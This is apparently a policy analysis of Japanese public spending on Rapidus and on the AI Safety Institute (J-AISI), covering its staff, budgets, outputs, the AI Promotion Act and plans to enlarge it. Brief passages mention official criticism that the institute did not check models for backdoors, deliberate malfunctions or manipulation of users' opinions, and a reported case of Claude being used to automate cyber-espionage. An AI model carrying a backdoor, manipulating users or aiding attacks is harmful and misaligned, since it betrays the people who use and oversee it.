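Rapidus has no record of mass production. In *スクープ！／ラピダス「27年度量産」絶望* (2026), the Japanese business magazine FACTA called production in fiscal 2027 hopeless and accused METI of uncritically accepting its outside reviewers' verdict. Akazawa rejected the reports of delay on 13 November 2026, pointing to a September review by outside experts. Rapidus also said it was still aiming for the second half of fiscal 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026).

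The later news about AI chips partly supports both sides, since the start date still stands for standard chips but the critics were right that the design kit had problems. The September review is harder to defend. If Rapidus needed stable SRAM by the summer and did not have it, the reviewers either missed the problem or did not think it threatened the schedule. METI could address this by publishing the milestones the reviewers used.

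Yokoyama sees finding customers and raising money as high barriers, and thinks Rapidus has yet to win the private sector's full confidence. Koike points to talks already under way with potential customers, and says the companies that invested came to understand Rapidus better as it explained its progress with prototypes. In early 2026, he also acknowledged that Rapidus had far to go, comparing it to a climber still on the first of a mountain's ten stages.

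Public exposure to Rapidus is rising, and the company will still need money after production starts. It plans a new generation of chips every two to three years, first 1.4 nm and then 1 nm, and could start building a second plant in fiscal 2027, according to Jiji Press' *Japan’s Rapidus May Start Building 2nd Chip Plant in FY 2027* (2025). If the state buys all the shares under discussion and guarantees ¥2 trillion of loans in full, it could lose about ¥5.3 trillion in the worst case. Half of that is research spending that the state will not get back directly even if Rapidus succeeds.

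METI says it monitors the project strictly and releases money in stages. These safeguards help only if METI weighs each new payment against what it can still achieve. By the end of fiscal 2027, the state will have put in about ¥3 trillion, and political pressure to protect that investment will be strong. But the money already spent is a poor reason to continue, because most of it will be unrecoverable whatever METI decides.

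If the state stopped funding Rapidus, FACTA has suggested, the factory could become TSMC's Hokkaido plant. Japan would then have another advanced fab, and the state might recover part of its money, but it would have spent several trillion yen on something closer to TSMC's Kumamoto plant than to the independent Japanese foundry it set out to build.

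## What money and staff did the AI Safety Institute start with?

The Cabinet Office's April 2026 plan for strengthening J-AISI, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, lists 31 staff, including people shared with IPA and RIKEN, and ¥380 million from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget. Only about 20 people worked at the institute full-time. The ¥380 million was a grant for one project, so the institute's total funding was probably higher.

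### The ¥380 million

The amount matches a grant from BRIDGE, a Cabinet Office programme that helps ministries put research to practical use. In January 2025, the programme's governing board awarded METI ¥380 million for a project to survey AI safety and spread the results, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和６年度補正予算措置分 研究開発と Society 5.0 との橋渡しプログラム（BRIDGE）の実施方針* (2025). METI planned a 15-month project, from January 2025 to March 2026, so the grant came to about ¥300 million a year. The money reached J-AISI through METI and then IPA, as an operating grant.

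METI gave J-AISI three tasks, each to be done partly by outside companies: expanding its network of foreign counterparts, surveying safety policies and tools in Japan and abroad, and developing evaluation methods that apply across industries. None of the tasks involved testing an AI model, so if J-AISI did little testing in this period, that was partly because METI had asked and paid it to do other things.

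BRIDGE funded seven projects on the safety of generative AI, worth ¥14 billion in total, and J-AISI's project received less than 3% of that. The largest grant, ¥5.25 billion, was for Japanese medical language models. A project on generative AI for offshore fish farming received ¥400 million, slightly more than J-AISI's. Another ¥1.5 billion went through NEDO to develop methods and test environments for evaluating generative AI, which is close to what one might expect a safety institute to do itself. J-AISI's director advised on the projects, and the institute was to use their results in its guides.

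The grant began 11 months after J-AISI's founding. Until then, IPA presumably funded the institute from its regular operating grant, and it probably kept paying the permanent staff that way. It is unclear how much this added. The Cabinet Office's table of AI spending for fiscal 2025 lists J-AISI as the central institution for AI safety but has no budget line for it. Neither of J-AISI's annual reports, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) and *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), has a section on its finances. No complete annual budget for the institute has been found, although IPA's plans and accounts might contain one.

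By a rough estimate, J-AISI had a little over ¥500 million a year. This adds the ¥300 million a year from BRIDGE to ¥240 million for 20 full-time employees, at an assumed annual cost to IPA of ¥12 million each.

That would be small even compared with Japan's AI budget. The same Cabinet Office table lists ¥600 million of the ¥196.9 billion for fiscal 2025 under AI safety and security. The total for safety was higher because the table lists some relevant work elsewhere, including ¥820 million for research on making AI models more transparent and reliable.

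A budget line first named J-AISI in the request for fiscal 2026. The Cabinet Office asked for ¥680 million, which J-AISI would share with related bodies, to help make AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, more secure. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 soon superseded this request with a much larger sum.

### Twenty full-time staff

J-AISI started full operations in April 2024, two months after its founding. Its deputy director, Kenji Hiramoto, gave the first staff figure at a JIPDEC seminar that July. Later figures come from J-AISI's annual reports, its recruitment guide *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025), and its presentation to officials *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI) 概要と2024-25成果* (2026).

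| Date | Staff |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | 25 or 26 |
| January 2025 | about 30, including part-time staff |
| December 2025 | 35, of whom 20 full-time |
| January 2026 | just over 30, of whom 20 full-time |
| March 2026 | about 30, including part-time staff |

The institute hardly grew after its first year. The fall in staff from 35 to just over 30 within a month probably reflects different ways of counting shared staff, since the number of full-time staff stayed the same.

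Both annual reports attribute slow hiring to a shortage of AI specialists and limits on public-sector pay. By January 2026, only three of the 12 ministries had lent J-AISI staff.

Most of its leaders were part-time too. Murakami, a former AI researcher at IBM, remained chief data officer at the insurer Sompo while directing J-AISI. Hiramoto also headed IPA's digital infrastructure centre, which left the second deputy director as the only full-time member of the executive team. Murakami's other job gives her experience of making AI work in a large company, which is useful because J-AISI writes mainly for companies. But J-AISI also needs to recruit quickly and compete for attention among 12 ministries, and a full-time director could help with both.

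In December 2025, J-AISI had seven teams, with fewer than three full-time staff per team. The teams covered strategy, frameworks, technology, practical use, security, standards and international work. Its broad definition of AI safety covers fairness, privacy, security and transparency, as well as physical, psychological and economic harm.

### Partner institutes and contractors

J-AISI relied on other organisations to make up for its small size. In August 2024 it signed partnership agreements with IPA and the four research institutes that take part in its work. In written answers that JIPDEC published after his talk, Hiramoto explained that IPA was a practical host because its security centre already gathered information on AI.

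The partners did much of the technical work. The National Institute of Informatics, for example, built a dataset to make Japanese language models' answers safer and more appropriate, which J-AISI then supplied to other countries under its own name. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology worked on standards for people and machines working together. J-AISI also hired private contractors, including the electronics company NEC, which helped build its automated evaluation tool.

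This makes sense for a small institute, since Japan's research institutes already had the expertise, but J-AISI had no authority over them. The Cabinet Office complained that J-AISI only used what its partners produced and had not managed to direct their work. J-AISI describes itself as a "virtual organization" whose members follow different rules on handling information, and says its many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly.

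### What J-AISI produced

J-AISI's best-known publications are two guides from September 2024. The first, on evaluating AI safety, sets out ten aspects of an AI system that developers and providers should check, including the quality of its data. The second explains red teaming. In March 2025, J-AISI extended the evaluation guide to systems that handle images and other media as well as text, and added detailed procedures to the red-teaming guide after trying them on a prototype system.

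Before a company could test anything, it had to turn the guides' general advice into specific questions and datasets, which takes specialist knowledge and some trial and error. In September 2025, J-AISI therefore released a free tool that automatically checks, among other things, whether an AI system produces harmful information. Companies can adapt the tool because J-AISI published its source code and test data. About ten companies joined a task force the next month to suggest improvements.

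Other guidance covered data quality, and guidance in early 2026 covered responding to AI incidents and appointing a chief AI officer. J-AISI also worked with METI on Japan's general AI guidelines for business, and compared them with the American framework for managing AI risks so that companies could see how the two correspond. Some of its staff helped draft international and Japanese standards. In March 2025 J-AISI set up a working group to try out safety evaluations in practice, with parts covering robotics, healthcare, data quality and certification. More than 30 organisations joined the group.

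J-AISI took part in joint tests of AI models. When the international network of safety institutes first met in November 2024, Japan and Singapore jointly led its work on evaluation in different languages. This work is particularly useful to Japan because a model that refuses a harmful request in English may not refuse it in Japanese. The network published reports on its second and third joint exercises in mid-2025. J-AISI also joined red-teaming events in Singapore in November 2024 and January 2026.

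On 29 October 2025, J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. They agreed to share information on evaluating models, develop tools and benchmarks for measuring models' abilities and risks, and exchange views on where AI is heading. The following month, Anthropic briefed J-AISI on a cyber-espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to automate most of the work.

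The briefing shows that the memorandum had some practical value, but the Cabinet Office's summary of the main terms does not mention testing models before their release. J-AISI presented the agreement as a first step towards wider cooperation with AI developers, which seems fair.

In its first year, J-AISI took part in about 60 talks and panel discussions in Japan, and 14 international exchanges and training sessions. That is a lot of outreach for an organisation of 30 people or fewer. It fits the role Hiramoto described in 2024, which was to give the government technical support behind the scenes rather than to act as a regulator.

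### The Cabinet Office's verdict

The Cabinet Office was blunt about the results. It first set out its criticism in January 2026, in *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, and repeated it in April:

- J-AISI lacked the research staff and equipment to build evaluation tools or evaluate AI systems itself, while its foreign counterparts had their own computing power and tested leading models before release.
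- It did not check AI systems for backdoors, hidden weaknesses that let an outsider take control, or for deliberate malfunctions and attempts to manipulate users' opinions.
- It had too few people and too little money, and so produced only safety guides for companies.

In January 2026, METI wrote that J-AISI's weak staffing and budget had left its safety and security work inadequate. It also warned that Japan was poorly prepared for advanced AI incidents whose causes are hard to trace.

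J-AISI's annual reports are more positive. In the second report, J-AISI acknowledged that it was small compared with its counterparts but said it brought experts together for "cutting-edge activities". It also wrote that "we developed" the evaluation tool, whereas the Cabinet Office described it as the work of NEC and other contractors, published in J-AISI's name.

Both accounts of the tool can be true, because an organisation can commission software and specify what it should do without writing the code. The Cabinet Office's statement that J-AISI produced only guides is too harsh, since the same page of its paper mentions the tool and the statement leaves out the joint tests. The Cabinet Office had a reason to stress J-AISI's weaknesses, because it was arguing for a larger institute and a share in supervising it.

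The Cabinet Office seems to be right on the most important point, though. J-AISI's two annual reports describe dozens of activities, but no evaluation of a leading commercial model that J-AISI carried out by itself. The government can't learn how dangerous a new model is just by releasing a test for others to use.

The criticism about security also holds up, although J-AISI did study the subject. In February 2025 it began holding regular meetings with security experts, which 11 industry groups later joined, and in March it published a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems. But the annual reports don't mention any examination of a particular model for a backdoor.

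### Compared with Britain and the United States

The table combines the Cabinet Office's comparison and the newer staff figures in J-AISI's second annual report. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| | Japan | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | February 2024 | November 2023 | February 2024 |
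| Staff according to the Cabinet Office | 31 | more than 200, including 90 specialists (September 2025) | about 30 (2024) |
| Staff according to J-AISI, March 2026 | about 30 | about 200 | about 60 |
| Funding | ¥380 million (one grant) | £100 million initially | $10 million in 2024 |
| Funding in yen | ¥0.38 billion | ¥21 billion | ¥1.6 billion |

The staff figures are the more reliable part of the comparison. Britain had nearly seven times as many staff as Japan, and the United States about twice as many. Both gaps would be wider if only full-time staff were counted, of whom Japan had 20, but neither the Cabinet Office nor J-AISI says how many of the foreign staff are part-time.

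In July 2024, Hiramoto said that most countries' institutes had 30 to 40 people, not many more than J-AISI's 25 or 26. By March 2026, the American institute had doubled in size and the British one had grown even more, while J-AISI had added about five people. J-AISI's second annual report also lists about 60 staff for the EU's AI Office, but this may be out of date because Hiramoto gave the same number in 2024.

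The funding figures are harder to compare because the Japanese one leaves out whatever IPA paid from its regular budget, and the British one is start-up money that may have covered more than a year. Taken at face value, Britain had about 55 times as much money as Japan, and the United States about four times as much. Using the rough estimate of ¥500 million a year for J-AISI, the United States had about three times as much. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office was still using an American budget figure from 2024, so the comparison does not show what either foreign institute spends now.

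Britain's money also paid for staff and resources that J-AISI did not have. According to the Cabinet Office, the British institute recruited university professors and former Google and OpenAI employees. It has special access to leading AI models and priority access to computing power, and has built its own tests and testing platform. A small team can't make up for lacking these by working harder. For instance, without access to a model before its release, J-AISI can only evaluate it once the public is using it.

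The American example suggests that the number of staff was not J-AISI's only problem. In 2024 the American institute also had about 30 people, yet it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Besides money, it had the advantage of dealing with American companies, which had more reason to cooperate because their own government could regulate them. It also belongs to a long-established agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Doubling J-AISI's staff would therefore not give it the same role unless foreign developers also agreed to let it test their models.

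### IPA's two roles

IPA houses J-AISI and also holds the state's shares in Rapidus. This could create a conflict of interest, because Rapidus needs AI companies as customers and J-AISI may one day have to publish a damaging evaluation of one of their models.

There is little evidence so far on whether IPA's Rapidus shares affect J-AISI's independence. IPA held no shares in Rapidus for almost all of J-AISI's first two years. The Cabinet Office's two critical papers do not mention the shares, but they are about what J-AISI can do, not its independence. The link is also indirect, because J-AISI studies AI systems, not the chips they run on.

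Moving J-AISI out of IPA would not remove the conflict entirely. METI controls how IPA uses the shares and also passes on J-AISI's project money. METI would have an interest in Rapidus's success whichever agency held the shares.

The companies that lend staff to J-AISI have a more immediate conflict of interest. Under the recruitment guide, IPA pays the company for the employee's salary. Once a month, the employee spends a day back at the company to report on the work and find out what the company needs. The company can hear about new, non-confidential developments and suggest what J-AISI should do. It can't bid for contracts on projects its employee works on, but can bid for J-AISI's other contracts.

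These terms are reasonable for an institute that writes guides, and they help it find specialists it could not otherwise afford. They would be less suitable if J-AISI began evaluating commercial AI systems, because an employee on loan could be judging a product made by their own company or a competitor. The guide has a rule for bidding, but it doesn't cover such conflicts of interest in evaluations.

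## What did the AI Promotion Act and the AI Strategy Headquarters change?

The AI Promotion Act of May 2025 set up the AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister, and requires the government to adopt a national plan for AI. It contains no fines, sets no budget and does not mention J-AISI. The headquarters has still helped J-AISI by giving Prime Minister Takaichi a meeting at which to call for a 200-person institute. The government also gave J-AISI far more money, ¥8.8 billion, through an economic package rather than the Act. The Act changed very little for chips because the ¥10 trillion framework and the law that finances it were already in place.

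### What is in the Act

The Diet passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Cabinet Office says the Act was needed because Japan was behind in developing and using AI and many people were anxious about the technology. In government surveys, 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI in 2024, compared with 69% in the United States and 81% in China. But the Japanese figure had been 9% a year earlier, so use was already growing quickly before the Act.

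The Act's purpose is to improve people's lives and develop the economy. It also treats AI as important to national security and aims to preserve Japan's ability to do its own AI research. It gives responsibilities to the state, local governments, research bodies, businesses and the public, and requires businesses to cooperate with the government's AI measures.

Article 19 creates the headquarters. The prime minister leads it, and every other minister is a member. It can ask ministries and other public bodies for help. Below it are a council of senior officials from every ministry, a committee of division heads, and a panel of 16 experts, mainly from business and universities.

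The government must also adopt an AI Basic Plan, which sets out its general approach. Article 13 requires guidelines on the proper development and use of AI. The headquarters adopted these guidelines on 19 December 2025. They cover ten subjects, including safety, fairness and privacy, and encourage organisations to act voluntarily.

Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to enforcement. Under it, the government gathers information on AI, analyses cases in which improper use has violated people's rights, and then guides or advises the companies involved. The Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to provide technical help with these investigations, for example on deepfakes, intellectual property and discrimination in hiring.

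If a recruitment company's AI system wrongly rejected older applicants, the government could investigate under Article 16, J-AISI could test the system for bias, and officials could advise the company to fix it. The company has a duty to cooperate, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing. Any fine would have to come from another law, such as an employment law.

The government defends the Act by arguing that criminal law and industry-specific laws already apply to AI, and that the Act adds to them without discouraging companies from using AI. This is reasonable for most AI products but less convincing for the most advanced models. A safety institute needs to test those models before release, and the Act does not let J-AISI demand access, so it still depends on foreign developers agreeing to cooperate.

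J-AISI opened 15 months before the Diet passed the Act, and its link to the Act is indirect. The Cabinet Office expects J-AISI to test AI models against the Article 13 guidelines and other guidance, and to feed the results into Article 16 investigations. A later government could give this work to another body without amending the Act. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) therefore goes too far in its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) when it describes the Act as giving J-AISI's establishment a basis in law.

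Funding for the Act's own work is also small. For fiscal 2026, the Cabinet Office requested ¥500 million to study AI trends and violations of people's rights. The budget provided only ¥91 million for the expert panel and what appears to be the same work. For fiscal 2027, the Cabinet Office has requested ¥449 million, which would also cover a review of the Act and preparations for hosting an international AI summit.

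### The decisions of December 2025

Most of the plans to enlarge J-AISI date from a few weeks at the end of 2025:

| Date | Decision | For J-AISI |
|---|---|---|
| November | Economic package, followed by the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget | ¥8.8 billion |
| By 12 December | Draft of the first Basic Plan | Twice the staff, "immediately" |
| 19 December | LDP recommendation | 60 staff soon, and stable funding |
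| 19 December | Prime minister's instructions to the headquarters | 200 staff |
| 23 December | Cabinet approval of the Basic Plan | Twice the staff, with the British institute's size as the benchmark |

The LDP made five requests:

- The government should increase J-AISI's staff from 30 to 60 as soon as possible, using the supplementary budget.
- Every ministry should lend J-AISI staff, and those most involved in digital policy should lend several people each.
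- J-AISI should be able to pay experts more than civil servants earn, and to set their pay flexibly.
- The Cabinet Office should become a joint supervisor of J-AISI's work, and both it and METI should provide stable operating grants.
- The government should consider hosting an AI summit soon.

The LDP wanted developers around the world to commission J-AISI to evaluate their most advanced models before release. J-AISI would rely on other public agencies and private companies at first, and build its own technical capacity later. The party also wanted J-AISI to get better at evaluating cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders were both starting to use AI.

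The same day, Takaichi told AI Strategy Minister Onoda and Industry Minister Akazawa to bring in people from every ministry, from industry and from universities, aiming for 200 staff, "on a par with Britain". She gave no deadline. She also told Akazawa to develop a Japanese foundation model for robots, and promised to invest more than ¥1 trillion in AI measures "for the time being".

Much of that ¥1 trillion may not have been new. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 included ¥438.0 billion for AI and the draft budget for fiscal 2026 included ¥502.7 billion, for a total of ¥941 billion. This excludes programmes whose AI share the Cabinet Office could not separate out.

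The Basic Plan that the cabinet approved four days later has four headings: using AI, developing it, making it trustworthy, and adapting society to it. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported that some people at an expert panel's meeting had asked for numerical targets for AI use and for public and private investment. The government refused because it thought it was too early to set them. J-AISI's staffing was therefore one of the few items in the plan with a number, which makes it easier to check.

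The doubling was already in the draft when the LDP made its recommendation, so the party was backing a plan officials had written. It mainly added practical proposals for higher pay, secondments and stable funding. The 200 figure came from the prime minister, and the Basic Plan did not adopt it as a target.

### What the ¥8.8 billion buys

The ¥8.8 billion is 23 times J-AISI's earlier grant of ¥380 million. METI's projects run from January 2026 to March 2027, so the funding comes to about ¥7 billion a year. The Cabinet Office transferred the money to METI on 30 January 2026, for METI to pass on to IPA.

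The government wants J-AISI to develop its own evaluation tools, with a dedicated test environment and computing power, and to look at security as well as safety. The Cabinet Office lists four main uses for the money:

- methods for checking whether AI systems' answers in Japanese are safe, which J-AISI will share with companies
- guidelines and checking tools for AI agents
- research on the safety of robots that work alongside people, by the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology
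- a study to prepare for testing advanced models, agents and physical AI before release

Not all of this money is for J-AISI. METI plans to fund the robot research through a direct grant to the research institute, which will share its results with J-AISI. METI's plans give no amounts, so J-AISI's share of the ¥8.8 billion is unclear. IPA will also pay private companies to do much of the work.

In January 2026, METI set targets for J-AISI's work on agents and benchmarks. By March 2027, J-AISI is to produce one guide to the latest AI systems, one tool for checking their risks, three sets of training and test data, one evaluation program, and a scheme for certifying AI systems. The benchmarks are to cover subjects such as bias, information leaks, medical and legal questions, and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules).

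For the robot project, a working group at J-AISI has chosen two cases to test, partly in simulation. One is a café robot that takes orders and brings them to customers, and the other is a small vehicle that drives itself on public roads while a person supervises it remotely. The group plans to examine collision risks and psychological risks. Separately, the research institute must test its own methods on four AI products or services by March 2027.

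These projects suit a country that wants more robots in its shops and factories, and few other governments are likely to test AI in Japanese as thoroughly. But METI's targets are mostly for numbers of documents, datasets and tools. None requires J-AISI to evaluate a leading commercial model, although the Cabinet Office had criticised the institute mainly for not doing this. The Cabinet Office's list includes only a study to prepare for such tests.

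Some of the work has started. In May 2026, J-AISI held an event for JAI-Trust, a project to build a Japanese benchmark for the safety and security of generative AI.

### From 31 staff towards 200

The Cabinet Office published a roadmap in April 2026, when J-AISI had 31 staff. It sets targets of 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. Takaichi asked for 200, but the roadmap gives no date for reaching that number. If J-AISI kept adding 20 people a year after fiscal 2026, it would reach 200 in fiscal 2033.

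Britain will probably not stand still in the meantime. Its institute was already aiming for 300 staff.

To speed things up, the Cabinet Office began asking ministries in mid-February 2026 to lend J-AISI staff. It had 13 posts in mind, though the number was not final:

| Work | Posts |
|---|---|
| Safety guidelines for fields such as healthcare, robotics, finance and education; data quality; certification | 5 |
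| Management, including budgets, contracts and hiring | 3 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Cooperation with foreign institutes | 1 |
| A survey of how people and companies use AI, including improper use | 1 |

Adding all 13 would bring J-AISI to 44 people, still 16 short of 60. The ministries' staff would mostly be mid-ranking officials, and few of the posts involve testing AI systems. To evaluate advanced models, J-AISI will therefore depend on the researchers and engineers it hires itself. It has struggled to hire them at public-sector salaries, and METI and IPA were working on new pay rules in early 2026.

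Secondments are also temporary. The Cabinet Office wanted the officials to start between April and July 2026 and stay for one or two years. The first group will have left by the time J-AISI is supposed to have 100 staff, so it will have to replace them as well as grow.

The April figure of 31 is the latest known headcount. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office still described the doubling as a plan, and J-AISI gave no headcount in its overview that month. The overview lists three deputy directors, one more than before. J-AISI has until March 2027 to reach 60, but it will probably need a large intake in the second half of 2026 to get there.

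The Cabinet Office's plan for the larger institute borrows from several countries. Britain and the United States test models themselves, the EU relies more on legislation, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea work closely with their research communities. Under the plan, J-AISI would develop benchmarks with companies, which could then test their own products. It would also have enough expertise to run its own tests and help the government write rules where necessary.

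J-AISI is to build its test environment in fiscal 2026 and then start evaluations. These would cover whether AI can help people make chemical and biological weapons, as well as deepfakes and copyright infringement. J-AISI hopes to test new products from companies it has cooperation agreements with, such as Anthropic. The same roadmap forecasts that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, will come into use within the roadmap's three-year span. If that forecast is right, J-AISI will have about 100 people to do its most difficult work.

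In consultations on the plan in March 2026, participants told the Cabinet Office that J-AISI should set priorities that fit its resources and timetable. This was good advice, because the plan covers guidelines, benchmarks, certification, standards, incident reports, security and foreign aid, and even 100 people could not do all of that well.

The plan also gives J-AISI the purpose of making Japan the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI in, a slogan from the Basic Plan. Safety testing can serve that purpose, because companies are more willing to use AI they trust. But a tester that is supposed to make AI development easier may find it awkward to publish results that keep a popular product off the market. The plan separately makes J-AISI responsible for helping to prevent AI from threatening people's lives and national security, which may be the more important part of its job.

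### Joint supervision and money after March 2027

The Cabinet Office leads Japan's AI policy, but J-AISI belongs to an agency that METI and the Digital Agency supervise. The Cabinet Office therefore had to transfer the ¥8.8 billion to METI first. If it also supervised the agency, the Cabinet Office could fund J-AISI directly and would have a formal say in its work.

The change requires amending the law. In April 2026, the Cabinet Office said the government needed to consider it, along with stable funding, by the end of the spring. There is no sign that the Diet has passed such an amendment. J-AISI's July 2026 overview still lists METI and the Digital Agency as IPA's supervisors, although that page is marked as correct as of April 2025 and could be out of date.

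By comparison, the government gave IPA the power to invest in chips less than three months after the cabinet approved the bill. That bill came with a large budget, and a company was waiting for the support. Joint supervision of a 31-person institute is a much smaller matter and may have to wait for a suitable bill.

Another supervisor would not necessarily make J-AISI more effective, since it already deals with 12 ministries. Joint supervision would be most useful if it brought a regular grant from the Cabinet Office, and if METI and the Digital Agency gave up some control in return.

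The regular grant matters more because J-AISI can buy data and tools with one-off money but can't easily use it to offer a good researcher a permanent job. The initial budget for fiscal 2026 did not solve this problem. The Cabinet Office and METI list ¥1.1 billion in it for making AI trustworthy, mainly ¥0.8 billion for research on transparent and reliable models and ¥0.1 billion for investigations under the Act.

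J-AISI's funding for fiscal 2027 is also uncertain. The AI portion of the Cabinet Office's August 2026 budget request does not mention the institute, but it includes ¥100.9 billion for a new programme to promote AI for particular industries, which would also fund evaluations of the safety and risks of high-performance AI. Some of this money could go to J-AISI, because the programme is part of the same budget as BRIDGE, the source of the institute's earlier ¥380 million. METI might also provide some funding through IPA's regular grant.

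### What changed for chips and AI development

The headquarters has had less influence on industrial policy, where METI already had a plan, a budget and a financing law. The AI and chip working group came from Takaichi's growth strategy, which makes Onoda and Akazawa jointly responsible for the AI and chip roadmap.

The processes for the Basic Plan and the growth strategy overlap. Takaichi told the headquarters in December that the next Basic Plan should include a roadmap with investment targets. The cabinet approved the second Basic Plan on 14 July 2026 and the growth strategy a week later. The Cabinet Office's summary of the plan has no investment total, so the government seems to have kept setting investment levels mainly through the growth strategy.

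The second plan focuses on AI agents, AI for particular industries, and physical AI. It calls for "AI sovereignty", which means being able to keep important systems running if foreign suppliers cut Japan off, while still working with friendly countries. AI sovereignty includes computing power and electricity, so the plan supports the same goals as the framework. Like the first plan, it includes a commitment to set suitable benchmarks and monitor them. It also still includes strengthening J-AISI, now listed with hosting an AI summit in a line on international cooperation.

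The Cabinet Office sorts the government's AI spending by the Basic Plan's headings. The figures for the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget come from the working group's briefing, and the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* confirms the total for fiscal 2026:

| Heading (¥ billion) | Fiscal 2025, supplementary | Fiscal 2026, initial |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI | 50.2 | 43.8 |
| Developing AI | 360.5 | 455.9 |
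| Making AI trustworthy | 24.0 | 1.1 |
| Adapting society to AI | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Total | 438.0 | 502.7 |

Work on making AI trustworthy received 5.5% of the AI money in the supplementary budget and 0.2% of the AI money in the initial budget. The Basic Plan puts trustworthy AI at the centre of Japan's strategy, but most of the spending is on development, and the spending on trust is mostly one-off. Some of the development money should also make AI safer, for example by giving companies better data, so the table somewhat understates the total effort.

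The foundation model for robots is the only large industrial project where the headquarters might have made a difference. In the summer of 2025, ministries requested ¥188.9 billion for AI programmes in fiscal 2026, plus some items without a stated amount. The final figure was ¥502.7 billion, and the ¥387.3 billion for the robot model is larger than the whole increase. Takaichi gave the instruction to build the model shortly before the government finalised its draft budget. But a project of that size takes much longer to prepare, so she was probably confirming a decision that METI and the Ministry of Finance had already largely made. The 2025 financing law had also already allowed the government to borrow for such models.

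The LDP has since asked METI to aim higher than its first goal of matching existing open models. In its white paper, the party says it wants the project to produce a foundation for AI agents by 2027 that matches the world's top models on a widely used index.

### How much did the Act cause?

| Change | Main cause | Did the Act matter? |
|---|---|---|
| ¥10 trillion framework | Economic package of November 2024 | No |
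| New bonds, and IPA's power to invest in chips | Financing law of April 2025 | No |
| AI and chip working group | Growth strategy | Very little |
| Foundation model for robots | METI's plans and the growth strategy | A little, at most |
| J-AISI's ¥8.8 billion | Economic package of November 2025 | Indirectly |
| Plans to enlarge J-AISI | Prime minister, LDP and Basic Plan | Partly |
| Guidelines and Article 16 investigations | The Act | Yes |

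The two J-AISI rows in the middle of the table are the hardest to judge. METI cites the Act and the Basic Plan to justify J-AISI's funding, but ministries usually cite the newest law when they ask for money, and the government did not need the Act to give J-AISI more. Prime Minister Kishida ordered the institute's creation in December 2023 at a meeting of an earlier AI council, without any new law.

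The government had other reasons to act. Anthropic had reported an attack in November 2025 in which AI did most of the hacking, Britain's institute had grown far larger than Japan's, and Takaichi had promised more public investment in general. J-AISI's partner ministries had also held informal meetings about the institute between May and July 2025, before the headquarters existed. J-AISI would probably have received a sizeable increase even without the Act, though perhaps a smaller or later one.

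The Act's clearest contribution is to give ministers and the LDP a regular occasion to ask whether J-AISI has grown as promised, because the government intends to revise the Basic Plan every year for now. Before the Act, J-AISI appeared in a broader annual strategy for science and technology, where it was easier to overlook.

The headquarters may also make it harder for ministries to ignore J-AISI. Few of J-AISI's partner ministries had lent it staff by January 2026. The Cabinet Office has since presented a request for 13 people to the headquarters' committee of division heads from every ministry. The headquarters can only ask for cooperation, but a minister who refused would be rejecting an instruction the prime minister gave in person.

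## How large is the gap, and which comparison is fair?

In its two latest budgets, Japan set aside about ¥170 under its chip and AI framework for every ¥1 it gave J-AISI. Other reasonable comparisons give ratios from about 40 to 1 to several thousand to 1. The fairest comparison for judging the government's priorities is between spending on developing AI and spending on making it trustworthy, a ratio of about 33 to 1. None of these ratios shows whether J-AISI has enough to do its job. For that job, it lacks permanent specialists and access to unreleased models more than it lacks money.

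### The main ratios

| Comparison | ¥ billion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Framework's yearly average and J-AISI's first known grant | 1,429 ÷ 0.38 | 3,800 to 1 |
| Framework's two latest budgets and J-AISI's new money | 1,491.5 ÷ 8.8 | 170 to 1 |
| All ministries' spending on developing AI and J-AISI's new money | 816.4 ÷ 8.8 | 93 to 1 |
| Framework's robot model and J-AISI's new money | 387.3 ÷ 8.8 | 44 to 1 |

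The first ratio divides ¥10 trillion by seven years and then by ¥380 million. It compares a political pledge, which includes loan guarantees, with money the Diet had voted. Even so, it is close to the ratio from a proper comparison within one budget. The fiscal 2024 supplementary budget gave the framework ¥1.463 trillion and J-AISI ¥380 million, or 3,850 to 1. IPA was probably also paying J-AISI's permanent staff, so the ¥380 million probably understates the institute's resources. Using the rough estimate of ¥540 million a year for the whole institute lowers the first ratio to about 2,600 to 1.

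The second ratio is better because both amounts come from the same two budgets, the supplementary one for fiscal 2025 and the initial one for fiscal 2026. The ratio fell from 3,850 to 170 almost entirely because J-AISI's funding grew, since the framework received about as much as before. But some of the ¥8.8 billion goes to a partner institute for robot research. If J-AISI kept only half of that ¥8.8 billion, the ratio would be about 340 to 1.

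The third ratio leaves out chip factories. It uses the Cabinet Office's figures for AI development, which are ¥360.5 billion in the supplementary budget and ¥455.9 billion in the initial budget. These figures still include some hardware, such as ¥17.7 billion for supercomputing and ¥11.5 billion for next-generation communications networks in fiscal 2026.

The last ratio covers only the one item in the framework's two latest budgets that is clearly for AI models. The supplementary budget also included ¥153.7 billion for chip research and AI models combined. If all of that went to models, the ratio would be 61 to 1, so the true ratio for the framework's AI money is probably between 44 and 61 to 1.

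### The AI budget by category

The Cabinet Office also sorts all ministries' AI spending by purpose. It has changed the categories twice, so the table combines development, use and skills to match the broad "innovation" category of fiscal 2025. The safety column uses the closest available category: "safety and security" in fiscal 2025, "appropriateness" in the fiscal 2026 request, and "making AI trustworthy" since then.

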